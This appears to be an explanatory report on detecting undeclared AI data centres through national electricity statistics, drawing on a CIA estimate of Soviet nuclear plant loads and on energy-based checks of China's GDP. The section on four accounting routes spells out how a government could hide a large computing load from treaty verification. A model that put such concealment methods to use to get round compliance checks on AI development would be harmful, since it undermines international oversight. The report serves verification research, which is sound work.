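# Finding Undeclared Industrial Load in National Electricity Statistics

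## What an electricity balance is and where a hidden load would appear

An electricity balance records how much electricity entered a territory in a given period, usually a year, and where it went. Energy ministries and statistical offices compile one for almost every country. One side lists generation and net imports. The other lists losses in the wires and consumption by power stations, factories, offices and homes. Grids store very little electricity, so the two sides have to be physically equal, but the recorded figures almost never match. Statisticians report the gap as a separate line called the statistical difference, or residual.

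Could that leftover, or an odd movement in one sector's consumption, reveal a large undeclared electricity user? The question has become practical because of proposals to limit the training of advanced AI systems by treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that some governments would see an advantage in breaking such an agreement, so the others would need ways to check compliance. The first step is to find out where the computing hardware is, which they would do mainly by tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, using inspectors and cameras or a mechanism on the chip that proves its location. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to detect and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites.

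They also want inspectors to watch data centres, with good reason. Chip tracking depends on a correct initial count, and any chips a government set aside before that count would be outside the system. A search that began from the power supply would not have this weakness.

### How much electricity an undeclared site would use

Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, at 700 watts. It rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, because the processors, memory, networking and fans also need power. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Cooling and power conversion in the building add to this figure, while running servers below their maximum reduces it. Analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so 100,000 H100-equivalents of current hardware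 need well under 130 MW.

National statistics record energy over a year, not power at a given moment. Average load is annual consumption divided by the hours in a year. A 1 MW load running for all 8,760 hours uses 8,760 MWh, or 8.76 GWh. A 10 MW site therefore uses 87.6 GWh a year, a 100 MW site 876 GWh, and a 500 MW site 4,380 GWh, or 4.38 TWh. The 100,000 H100s come to roughly 1,140 GWh a year.

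Smaller sites may matter too. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could link several sites of around 5,000 chips each to carry out one large training run in secret. At 1.3 kW per chip, each site would draw 6.5 MW and use 57 GWh a year.

Annual totals also understate a load that starts partway through the year. A 100 MW data centre that starts up on 1 October adds only 221 GWh to that year's total, about as much as a 25 MW site running since January.

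### The terms of the balance

The whole account fits on one line:

generation + imports − exports = losses + energy industry use + final consumption + statistical difference

Two sets of international rules define the terms. The United Nations' *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics* (2018) sets out concepts for every country. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly rich energy-consuming countries, collects the data through a yearly questionnaire that it shares with the UN and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The IEA's *Electricity and Heat Annual Questionnaire 2024 and Historical Revisions* (2025) contains the instructions.

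Generation here means gross generation, which power companies measure at the generator's terminals, before the power station takes its own supply. Imports and exports are counted when electricity crosses the political border, and power that passes through a country counts as both. Energy industry use covers the electricity used by power stations' pumps, lights and fuel-handling equipment, and by coal mines, oil refineries and similar plants. The IEA also includes nuclear fuel production in this category, which would cover a uranium enrichment plant. Final consumption is what remains for end users in manufacturing, transport, households, commercial and public services, and farming.

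Losses are either technical or non-technical, and the difference matters for hidden loads. Technical losses are electricity that turns to heat in lines and transformers, and engineers can estimate them from the physics of the network. Non-technical losses are electricity that people use without paying for it, because of theft, a faulty meter or a missing customer record. The United Nations counts theft within losses. The IEA's form has a separate line for non-technical losses, but a country can fill it in only if it has some idea of the amount.

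The IEA calculates the statistical difference in two steps. It subtracts losses from the electricity supplied to get "calculated" consumption, then subtracts the "observed" consumption that countries find in their surveys of end users. The United Nations orders the rows differently but gets the same result, total supply minus total recorded use. A positive figure means that more electricity was supplied than was recorded as used or lost. An undeclared user on the grid would push the figure up.

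Many innocent errors would also produce a difference between recorded supply and recorded use. The United Nations lists sampling mistakes and sources that cover different periods or areas, and it recommends that countries investigate any large difference because it is a sign of inaccurate or incomplete data. A small difference is not alarming. The UK government's *DUKES 2026 Annexes A–J* (2026), the notes to Britain's yearly energy digest, treats a modest difference as better than none, because a difference of exactly zero suggests that a data provider has altered a figure to make the account balance.

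Published balances are often in terajoules, which convert to gigawatt-hours at 3.6 TJ per GWh. *What we can learn from an energy balance theory and practice* (2019), a set of teaching slides from the United Nations Statistics Division (UNSD), shows an electricity difference of 29 TJ in a sample balance for a "Country Z". That is 8 GWh, the yearly consumption of a load just under 1 MW. A 100 MW data centre would use 3,154 TJ a year.

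### Who reports what

Statisticians have to collect generation and consumption data from different organisations, because no single organisation has both. The operator of a power station knows how much electricity left the plant but not who used it. A company that sells electricity knows what its customers' meters recorded and does not need to know which plant the power came from.

The UK government's *Electricity statistics* methodology gives a fair example of how a country collects these figures. Every month the energy department surveys the major power producers, which account for around 80% of generation, and about 95% of them reply. For cross-border flows, the department uses half-hourly data from the national system operator. Elexon, which settles accounts in the wholesale market, provides figures for losses on the high-voltage network, and the 15 regional distribution companies report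 their own losses. Another monthly survey asks electricity suppliers for their sales by type of customer. It goes to suppliers with about 96% of the market, and roughly nine in ten of them reply.

Some companies generate electricity mainly for their own use, such as a steelworks or sugar mill with its own power plant. The international term for them is autoproducers, and British statisticians call them autogenerators. The department surveys a panel of them every quarter and fills in the rest from registers of combined heat and power plants and renewable generators.

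Supply figures tend to be more accurate than consumption figures because they come from a limited number of large plants and cables, all with good meters. Consumption figures come from millions of meters that suppliers read at different times, and suppliers keep correcting their returns for months as readings come in. Each correction produces a revision, which is a change to a figure already published.

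The difference between supply and use is useful as evidence only because the two figures come from separate sources. If one company supplied both, the two sides would always match and nobody could learn anything from them. The UK government's *Energy Balance Methodology Note* lists checking the consistency of basic statistics as one purpose of a balance.

British statisticians, however, trust the supply figures more, so they adjust the demand figures until the two nearly balance, typically by 5 to 7% of what the surveys showed. They do this by judgement, considering the economy and past trends, and may move consumption from one category to another. The published difference between supply and demand is what remains after these adjustments, and in Britain it stays within 0.5% either way. The adjustments may therefore already have removed a hidden load from the published difference.

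### One data centre, four ways of entering the books

This example uses an invented country that supplies 50 TWh a year, roughly the scale of Portugal, with an average load of about 5,700 MW. Losses are 7% of supply, and the statistical difference is 200 GWh, or 0.4% of supply. A new data centre then draws 100 MW all year round, 876 GWh in total. The table leaves out the small extra loss from carrying this power and holds everything else constant.

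| GWh a year | Supply | Losses | Energy industry use | Commercial and public services | Other final consumption | Statistical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 50,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 31,800 | 200 |
| On the grid, missing from consumption records | 50,876 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 31,800 | 1,076 |
| No meter, losses found by subtraction | 50,876 | 4,376 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 31,800 | 200 |
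| No meter, losses estimated separately | 50,876 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 31,800 | 1,076 |
| Metered, under services | 50,876 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 12,876 | 31,800 | 200 |
| Own generator, outside the statistics | 50,000 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 31,800 | 200 |

Detection is easiest when the data centre takes power from the grid but its consumption never reaches the statisticians. The omission could be accidental, for instance if the site bought from a supplier too small for the survey, or deliberate, if an official told the supplier to leave the customer out. Power stations report the extra generation and the network company knows that it delivered the power, but it is missing from recorded consumption. The difference between supply and recorded consumption therefore rises from 0.4% to 2.1% of supply. The IEA asks countries to explain any major difference on a remarks page.

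Even so, the result depends on the difference before the load was added. Suppose the same country had started with a difference of −600 GWh because its suppliers overstated their sales. The data centre would then move it to +276 GWh. The discrepancy would be smaller with the undeclared load than without it, so an analyst who checked only for large discrepancies would see less cause for concern. The analyst needs to look instead for a change from one year to the next that is large compared with the line's usual variation. The detection floor is the smallest load that stands out in this way at a stated rate of false alarms.

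British-style balancing would also make the load harder to find. Raising the invented country's final consumption by 5% to match supply would add 2,190 GWh, two and a half times what the data centre uses. The missing load would then appear in the statistics as slightly higher consumption in shops and factories.

If the site has no working meter, how its consumption appears in the balance depends on how the country calculates its losses. *Energy Balance and Technical Losses in an Electrical Network* (Abbès, 2022) describes the standard method for a network company, which takes total losses from the balance and subtracts technical losses, estimated in a separate engineering assessment, to get non-technical losses. By that method the 876 GWh is counted as losses, which rise from 7% to 8.6% of supply, and a company that has done its engineering assessment properly will see that the increase is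 non-technical.

Other countries estimate losses without this subtraction, and then the unmetered load goes into the statistical difference. Britain's treatment of theft shows how this can happen. The department assumes that thieves take a fixed 0.3%, a figure from a 2004 consultation paper by the energy regulator Ofgem, so more theft would not change the percentage. The hidden load can also be split between losses and the statistical difference. If the invented country's statisticians applied last year's 7% loss rate to this year's higher supply, 61 GWh of the hidden load would go into losses and the other 815 GWh into the difference.

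A private thief is unlikely to take 100 MW at a single point. A load of that size needs a substation and a high-voltage line, and the grid operator's engineers would know about it long before any statistician did. Unmetered use on this scale more likely involves many smaller sites or a complicit utility.

In the most ordinary case, the supplier meters the site, bills it and reports the sale, so supply and consumption rise together and the difference between them does not change. The international form has no separate line for data centres. The IEA places Division 63 of the UN's classification of economic activities, which includes data hosting, under commercial and public services, in the same row as hotels, banks, schools and hospitals. In the invented country that row grows by 7.3%, a large rise for one year. A careful analyst would notice it but could not tell from the number whether the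 cause was a secret computing site, a hot summer, a run of new shopping centres or a supplier that had reclassified its customers.

Someone could make the load harder to spot by spreading its consumption over several headings, since the 876 GWh would raise total final consumption by 2%. A military site would be easier to hide, because both sets of rules put defence under "not elsewhere specified", where the IEA also places any consumption for which a country has given no separate figure. The IEA asks for an explanation of what the heading contains, but "defence" would be a true answer. Manufacturing has a similar catch-all row, and the IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the guide to its published database, warns that most countries have trouble breaking industrial use down by branch.

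A data centre with its own generators and no grid connection may leave no trace in the balance, although the IEA's rules say autoproducers are supposed to report everything they generate. Full reporting would add 876 GWh to both generation and consumption, so the statistical difference would not change. If the plant never reports, the balance omits the same amount from both sides. The United Nations accepts that collecting data from such producers is hard, and it allows countries where they generate little to collect only totals or make estimates. A new plant missing from both the survey panel and the registers could easily go uncounted.

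Gas turbines that convert half the energy in their fuel into electricity would burn about 1,750 GWh of gas a year to supply 100 MW. If the gas came by pipeline, the company that sold it would have a record. The next place to look would be the gas statistics, which also have a statistical difference.

In all these cases the evidence comes late. The IEA's April 2026 edition has electricity balances up to 2024 for OECD members, which are mostly wealthy economies. For most other countries, full balances stop at 2023, with provisional totals for 2024. Britain is quicker and published its 2025 figures in July 2026. A data centre that started operating in January 2025 would have been running for well over a year before any IEA balance could include it.

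The choice among these routes depends largely on who is hiding the load and from whom. A company that hides a site from its own government faces a utility and a statistical office that would both like to find it. Scher and Thiergart instead consider a government with ample resources that wants to deceive other governments. Such a government can tell its utility which heading to record the load under, and its statistical office can alter either side of the account before publishing it. A gap would appear only if the people keeping the secret forgot about the people compiling the balance or could not give them orders. A foreign analyst who suspected such a government would need a figure for at least one side of the balance from a source other than that government.

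## The CIA's estimate of power use at Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals

In the late 1950s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to know how much electricity the secret Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals were using, but the Soviet government censored everything that appeared in print about power in the region. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by the CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how a colleague worked out an answer, starting from a photograph in a popular magazine. Lowenhaupt took part in the work and wrote the account for the agency's classified in-house journal. He was proud of the work, but later research on Soviet uranium plants allows a partial check of his account.

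### Why electricity mattered

Uranium for bombs has to be rich in uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. A gaseous diffusion plant turns uranium into a gas and pumps it through porous barriers. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, get through slightly more often, so each pass raises their share by a tiny amount. A plant making bomb material needs thousands of passes. Compressors push the gas through them day and night and use most of the plant's electricity. For a given design, a plant that uses twice the electricity does twice the enrichment. The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 2,000 MW, according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

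Estimating the power going into a Soviet plant was therefore a step towards estimating how many bombs the Soviet Union could make. The Urals mattered most. The main complex for producing plutonium, the other bomb material, was near Kyshtym in the south. A gaseous diffusion plant stood at Verkh Neyvinsk, north of the regional capital Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). The CIA did not know the purpose of an atomic complex in a closed area further north, near Nizhnyaya Tura.

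### Two ways to estimate the load

The CIA's economic analysts tried to estimate how much electricity each atomic region generated and how much its towns and ordinary factories consumed. The remainder would be the nuclear plants' consumption. They worked in kilowatt-hours, which suit ordinary industry because its demand rises and falls.

Charles Reeves was an engineer who read technical Russian and had once controlled the flow of power around Boston for the city's electricity company. His job was to collect information on the power stations and transmission lines near each known or suspected nuclear site and to calculate how many megawatts reached it. A diffusion plant runs at a nearly constant load, so a figure in megawatts converts directly into annual consumption.

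CIA managers doubted that either method would produce reliable figures, even if the analysts combined them. The Soviet authorities treated the generation, transmission and use of power in the Urals as secret, and foreigners could visit little beyond the three main cities. The CIA had only two serious studies of the whole network, both prepared by German intelligence for the German general staff in 1944.

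### Reading the control-room board

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a picture from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a Soviet illustrated magazine. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which engineers ran the Urals grid. A large diagram on the wall had panels for the power stations and substations, with lines connecting them. The censor had covered the names and meters with tape, and the edges of the picture cut off part of the diagram. Reeves had never seen a Russian control room, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols.

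The two men spent days listing the questions they had to answer before they could read the board. They did not know whether it covered the Sverdlovsk area or the whole Urals, or whether it included minor local lines. The simpler panels probably represented substations, and the dots on them could have stood for transformers or switches. If the dots were transformers, Reeves could count them to estimate the power passing through each substation, but otherwise he would have to calculate it from the number of lines and the output of the power stations at the other end.

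The first panel Reeves identified, a long one in the lower left corner, represented the hydroelectric station on the Kama river, near Perm. A meter hid most of the station's generators, but the arrangement of its outgoing lines matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. He also knew from published sources that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from the Kama station to a substation called South, which served Sverdlovsk. A third line reached South Substation from the east, starting at a large power station outside Chelyabinsk. By following these lines across the board, he could identify several other panels.

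He then checked his reading of the generator symbols against the findings of a British delegation that had visited two of the stations in 1957. The counts agreed, at eight generators for the Chelyabinsk station and five for a station north of Sverdlovsk. The board evidently covered the whole region, with south to the right, and with few exceptions showed only 110 and 220 kV lines.

Reeves needed three more months to be sure of the details and another two to work out what followed from them. He later counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. He was also lucky to get another copy of the magazine picture that showed slightly more of the top, from which he inferred a 220 kV substation at Verkh Neyvinsk, and a Soviet book for the fortieth anniversary of electric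 power in the Urals that contained a diagram of the network in 1945.

Reeves used the same book to trace the lines running south from the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet technical press had reported two 220 kV lines from there to Sverdlovsk, but the picture showed only one line reaching South Substation from the north. According to the book, the first line was 102 miles long and had opened in August 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. Other distances he checked were consistent with press reports of the miles of line built each quarter or year. Both lines ended at the diffusion plant, and a single line continued to the city.

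Photographs from unmanned balloons that the United States had sent drifting across the Soviet Union settled several other points. Some of the balloons were recovered late. One photograph showed the lines from the Kama station far south of where Reeves had expected them. South Substation therefore had to lie well south of Sverdlovsk, so its name was not, as he had worried, a cover for the substation at the diffusion plant. In another photograph, he judged from the width of the cut through the forest that a route probably carried two 110 kV lines. A balloon recovered from the water off Iceland had photographed the 220 kV route bypassing Nizhniy Tagil, a large industrial town. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply the two atomic sites.

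A hundred miles of cleared forest was harder to hide from the air than the plutonium plant. Bukharin recounts in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* that the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project wanted the plant beside a lake so that steam from cooling towers would not reveal it.

### The estimates of April 1959

Lowenhaupt does not set out the final arithmetic, but the principle is that power flowing into any part of a network must be used there or flow out again. An analyst who knows what the nearby stations generate and which lines leave the area can therefore work out how much power local customers use. Reeves, like the economists, was estimating use by subtraction. His area was small, with a few power stations and one dominant customer, while the economists had to cover a region full of cities, steelworks and railways.

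Capacities from a later report make the result plausible. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which interpreted aerial and satellite pictures for US intelligence, put the Nizhnyaya Tura station at 550 MW in *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961). If the station ran at full output, sent little power north and gave 100 MW to the complex next door, about 450 MW would be left for the lines to Verkh Neyvinsk. The Verkhniy Tagil station, which mainly served the diffusion plant, had 800 MW, with another 200 MW under construction. It was probably smaller when the magazine's photographer visited, because only five of its generators appeared on the control board. Reeves used that number to date the picture to between mid-1957 and July 1958.

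Reeves gave his estimates in April 1959. The table converts them into annual consumption on the assumption that the sites ran all year.

| Site | Estimated load | Range | Annual use | Check by U-2 spy plane, July 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 MW ± 15% | 850–1,150 MW | 8.8 TWh | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym, plutonium | 150 MW ± 30% | 105–195 MW | 1.3 TWh | None, because of cloud |
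| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose unknown | Up to 100 MW | – | Up to 0.9 TWh | Substation layout correct, no load figure given |

The U-2 photographs confirmed that the dots nearest the lines were switches, so Reeves had been right to work from lines and power stations. If his main figure was about 10% too high, the diffusion plant drew roughly 900 MW, which is inside his range. Both figures are estimates, because the photographs gave analysts a view of the equipment that Reeves had lacked but could not measure current. Gary Powers piloted the next U-2 to fly over Kyshtym, in May 1960, and a Soviet missile shot it down shortly afterwards.

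Reeves could give only an upper limit on power use at the smallest site, which was also the closest in size to a large data centre. The power figure did not show what the site was used for. Lowenhaupt reports that U-2 pictures revealed a place for making and storing nuclear weapons. Bukharin writes that the Americans learned its function only later, and that it had produced enriched uranium until the late 1950s. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) says the site housed an electromagnetic separator, which finished enriching uranium from the first diffusion plant. Such separators use large magnets and a lot of power, so part of the load may have come from a process that the CIA did not know was there.

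### How far the estimates were trusted

Lowenhaupt gives no figure from the economists' subtraction, and they had little data for it. The CIA's *Economic – Electric Power* (1953), a digest of Soviet publications, gives regional capacity and output only for 1935, 1937, 1940 and 1950 because the data for other years were too sparse. Even with a good figure for generation, the economists would still have had to estimate what every ordinary customer used. After April 1959 they spent a year with Reeves compiling a history of the power supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957. This work contributed to the final estimates, but it is unknown how accurate subtraction would have been without the flow analysis.

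In a joint estimate from February 1954, quoted by Bukharin, US intelligence analysts called the lack of evidence on Soviet enrichment capacity "one of the most serious gaps" in what was known about the atomic programme. By May 1965 the analysts considered their figures for the power going into the diffusion plants reasonably accurate, which they credited to aerial photographs and analysis of the grid. They were still very unsure how much enriched uranium the plants made with that power.

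Later estimates of the plant's capacity suggest how large this second uncertainty was. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium processed with the degree of enrichment. Podvig estimates that Verkh Neyvinsk had a capacity of about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957. A load of 900 MW uses 7.9 TWh a year, so the plant needed nearly 8,800 kWh per SWU. American diffusion plants later in the Cold War needed roughly 2,500. An analyst who assumed the American efficiency would have overestimated the plant's output by a factor of three and a half. Using Podvig's figures of roughly 210 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium and 20 kg per warhead, the analyst would have estimated about 750 warheads a year instead of 210. The comparison is rough because the plant was still growing and its capacity is an estimate.

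Efficiency also changed over time. By 1962, according to Podvig, Soviet engineers had doubled the capacity of the diffusion plant by upgrading its machines. If the plant's electricity use had stayed the same, an observer of the grid would not have noticed the increase.

The Americans completely missed the Soviet move to gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning and need only a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion does. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*, the wartime Manhattan Project had rejected centrifuges because they kept breaking down. The joint estimate of July 1964 called significant Soviet production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because of the size of the diffusion plants. But a pilot centrifuge plant had been running since 1957 at Verkh Neyvinsk,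 the site whose power supply Reeves had mapped. Bukharin writes that the full-scale plant was complete by 1964, while Podvig writes that it started up in three stages between 1964 and 1966. It raised the site's enrichment capacity by about 40%.

### Why a region was easier than a country

By Reeves's figures, the three sites drew a total of up to 1,250 MW. The National Photographic Interpretation Center put the generating capacity of the Urals at about 6,500 MW, so the sites' draw would have been equal to nearly a fifth of it. The date for the capacity total is blacked out in the declassified report of July 1961, but some of the individual plant figures are from 1958 and 1959. The total leaves out power arriving by a new high-voltage line from the Volga. Another 3,500 to 4,000 MW of capacity was planned or under construction. A CIA working list has about 10,490 MW in the Urals at the end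 of 1961, which would be consistent with the earlier total if most of those additions had been finished, although the two documents may draw the region's boundaries differently.

Power stations do not run at full output all year. Assuming they ran at 65% of capacity, the 6,500 MW would have produced about 4,200 MW on average, and the nuclear sites would have used 30% of it. If the economists could have estimated both generation and ordinary consumption to within 10%, with independent errors, the difference would have been uncertain by about 520 MW, or roughly 40% of the nuclear load. They would have known that a very large load was there, but they would have needed both figures to within 3 or 4% to match the precision that Reeves claimed for the diffusion plant.

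The same calculation would probably not work for the whole Soviet Union. Soviet power stations generated about 235 TWh in 1958, by the official count, or nearly 27,000 MW on average. The three Urals sites would have used less than 5% of that. With 10% errors in both generation and known use, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 3,700 MW, three times the load in question. Nuclear plants in Siberia would have added to the total load, but the analyst could not have told how much of it belonged to each site. The method is more promising for a smaller country, and outside analysts have since rebuilt an entire national electricity balance for North Korea.

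The Urals also suited Reeves because most of the region's power came from stations inside it, and he could trace it along a limited number of lines, nearly all at two voltages. The method could also be used in other places where the lines were visible. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *New 220-Kilovolt Power Line Anzhero-Sudzhensk to the City of Tomsk, USSR* records that photo-interpreters used pictures to confirm Soviet statements about a new line to Tomsk, in Siberia. But the atomic complex north of the city had its own power station, which Lowenhaupt puts at an estimated 400 MW in 1957, with more under construction. Lines from outside would have carried only the power that the site could not generate itself.

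### The sites were already known

The CIA had identified the three Urals sites before Reeves began, which allowed him to interpret the board. He could pick out their substations because they were large and no nearby city needed them. Of the clues in this case, an oversized substation comes closest to one that could be used to find a site from power data alone, but recognising it took a nearly complete map of the network and the towns it served.

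The CIA had learned about Soviet nuclear sites in other ways. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes evidence that came mostly from intercepted letters, defectors and purchase orders. In 1952 and 1953, agents found that a Soviet office in Berlin was buying several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year, and that at least one shipment went to a warehouse that served the atomic programme. The specifications suggested that the mesh was for gaseous diffusion barriers. Without such evidence, analysts could have attributed a 1,000 MW load at Verkh Neyvinsk to an aluminium smelter.

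Tomsk was a similar case. A German tailor who had been a prisoner there described a fenced area north of the city where 12,000 convicts had gone to work. A fur hat from another former resident carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. Lowenhaupt used the tailor's description to choose the target for a U-2 flight in August 1957, and the plant was there. He remarks that analysts had little chance of photographing a site unless they already knew fairly precisely where it was.

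By 1961 someone in US intelligence had tried to work in the other direction, from unexplained power to an unknown site. For its report, the National Photographic Interpretation Center was asked to search the area between Sverdlovsk and Verkhniy Ufaley, a town to the south, for new industry that might account for the large generating capacity there. The interpreters found none, but cloud hid much of the area. They did notice two probable 110 kV lines running into a cloud-covered district near the town of Arti, where their maps showed no customer that would need them. They suggested that the power might serve some undisclosed purpose, though they also had hints of a chemical works. Bukharin's table of the ten closed nuclear cities has none at Arti, so the lines probably led to something else.

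## Checking China's GDP against its electricity use

The CIA had to work out Soviet electricity figures because the Soviet government kept them secret. China publishes its figures every month, and for more than two decades economists have used its energy data to check its reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Many of them trust the growth figures less than the energy data. Several groups have run this check with a clear method and a stated margin of error, so their results give a fair idea of how large a fault in an official statistic electricity data can reveal.

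### Li Keqiang's three figures

At a dinner on 12 March 2007, Li Keqiang told the US ambassador to China, Clark Randt, that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. Li, who later became China's premier, was then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east. He said he judged Liaoning's economy by its electricity consumption, rail cargo volume and bank lending, and added with a smile that everything else was "for reference only". WikiLeaks later released the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's report of the conversation, *Fifth Generation Star Li Keqiang Discusses Domestic Challenges, Trade Relations with Ambassador* (2007).

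He explained why he trusted two of the three measures, rail freight and bank lending. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so customers pay for whatever appears in the records. The embassy noted no reason for his trust in electricity, but the same argument applies because utilities bill by the kilowatt-hour. Liaoning's electricity consumption rose 10% in 2006, while its GDP grew 12.8%.

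*The Economist* turned the remark into the "Keqiang index" in 2010. Li had not said how much each figure should count, so analysts chose their own weights. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) treats the index as a simple average of three growth rates and mentions another version from Bloomberg. *Measurement Muddle*, a review by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a third set of weights as the standard one. The Mises Institute's *Overcoming Chinese Communist GDP Myths* attributes that set to economists at Citibank. Clark and colleagues also estimated their own weights from satellite images.

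| Version of the index | Electricity | Bank loans | Rail freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "Standard" weights in the CSIS review | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Bloomberg | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Clark and colleagues' estimate | 33% | 59% | 8% |

Li had named electricity consumption, but Clark and colleagues used production. The choice makes little difference when judging GDP, because the two rise and fall together, but it is very important when looking for an undeclared load, which may show up in production but not in recorded consumption.

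### Rawski's comparison of output and energy

A factory that makes more steel or cement uses more energy, so in an industrialising country output and energy use normally rise together. *China's Economic Data* (Owyang and Shell, 2017) gives two more reasons to check China's GDP against its energy use. The statistical office developed in a planned economy to count physical quantities, and it adopted the international method of calculating GDP only in 1993. Outsiders can also verify some energy data without relying on the Chinese government. This second reason is stronger for imported oil than for electricity, because China generates nearly all its electricity itself.

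The best-known check of this kind is economist Thomas Rawski's *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?* (2001). According to the official yearbooks, China's inflation-adjusted GDP grew by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while its energy consumption fell by 12.8%. Rawski pointed out that, for both figures to be right, China would have had to cut the energy it used per unit of output by 30% in three years. He found this implausible, partly because Chinese power stations, coking plants and refineries had become less efficient at converting energy in 1998.

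He also compared China with other Asian economies during periods of fast growth. The last column of this table shows growth in energy use divided by growth in GDP, which economists call the energy elasticity.

| Economy and period | Real GDP growth | Growth in energy use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–61 | 52.8% | 40.1% | 0.8 |
| Taiwan, 1967–71 | 49.7% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| South Korea, 1977–81 | 21.6% | 33.6% | 1.6 |
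| China, 1987–91 | 31.8% | 19.8% | 0.6 |
| China, 1997–2001 | 34.5% | −5.5% | −0.2 |

Rawski then looked for an alternative to the official growth rate. Airlines cut domestic fares by 30–40% during a price war in 1998, and their customers were mostly people whose incomes were rising faster than average. Yet passenger miles on domestic routes rose by only 2.2%. He took 2.2% as an upper limit for economic growth that year, compared with the official figure of 7.8%. For the four years to 2001 he suggested total growth of between 0.4% and 11.4%, and he admitted that his figures were little more than guesses.

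A weakness of Rawski's comparison is that it used total energy, which in China meant mostly coal. According to the Wilson Center, total energy use in 1999 was 12% below its 1996 peak and coal use was 21% below, but consumption of electricity, oil and gas had kept growing. Rawski would have found a much smaller contradiction, if any, had he used electricity alone.

The coal figures then began to look less reliable than the GDP figures. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* reports that recorded coal consumption fell by 17% from 1996 to 2000 and then rose by 55% in the next four years. The energy elasticity swung between −0.59 and 1.19, a wider range than at any time since China's economic reforms began, and analysts started to doubt the energy data. China has since revised its coal figures upwards. Rawski may still have been right that officials exaggerated growth, since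 the airline evidence does not depend on coal. But a disagreement between two official series does not show which one is wrong, and in this case at least part of the error was in the series Rawski had used to check GDP.

### Testing whether the relationship had changed

The argument revived in 2012, when China's economy was slowing. According to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*, power company executives claimed they had been ordered not to report falling electricity use. Gordon Chang, a writer long sceptical about China, argued that electricity production normally grows faster than GDP, so its slow growth meant the economy had barely grown in the third quarter.

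In *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (2013), Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, measured how official GDP had moved with other indicators in the past and then checked whether the pattern had changed. This approach is more careful than assuming a fixed ratio between electricity and output.

They made one index from Li's three figures, using electricity production, and another from consumer sentiment, new construction, raw materials, air passengers and the value of new housing. They combined the figures using principal components, a technique that weights several series to best capture the movements they have in common. They estimated the link between each index and GDP growth from the start of 2000 to the third quarter of 2009, then used it to predict growth up to the end of 2012.

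Both indexes showed a slightly sharper slowdown than the official figures for the third quarter of 2012, which Chang had thought so bad, and faster growth than the official figures for the fourth. Neither difference was large in statistical terms. Official growth for the year was a little under 8%. Chang and the San Francisco economists used similar electricity data but reached very different answers because they made different assumptions about how electricity relates to GDP.

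Fernald and colleagues also wanted evidence that no Chinese official could have altered, so they used trade records from the United States, the European Union and Japan. Together, these three bought about half of China's exports and supplied about a third of its imports. Predictions from these records were sometimes far off, but they roughly matched the official slowdown.

As its authors point out, the test would have missed the exaggeration if officials had overstated growth by the same amount every year, because the overstatement would have been part of the pattern from the beginning.

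In a follow-up, *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) used trade records of other countries' exports to China from 2000 to 2014 as their main yardstick. They report that GDP became much more informative after 2008. Electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales together matched the yardstick best, without bank loans, one of Li's original three indicators. Adding GDP improved the match only slightly, and the most reliable predictor on new data did not include GDP.

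The San Francisco economists later developed this work into a regular tracker of the Chinese economy. In *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT*, Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel (2020) used it to check the official account of the economy during the pandemic. The tracker showed that activity collapsed in the first quarter of 2020 and was almost back to trend by the end of the third, in line with the government's figures.

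### Satellite lights as a referee

Clark and colleagues wanted to know how much weight to give each of Li's indicators. Nobody can observe true growth, so they needed a measure of it whose errors were unrelated to those in Chinese statistics. They chose the brightness of city lights at night, as recorded by US weather satellites. Clouds and ageing sensors distort these readings, but the distortion doesn't depend on whether local officials inflate their figures.

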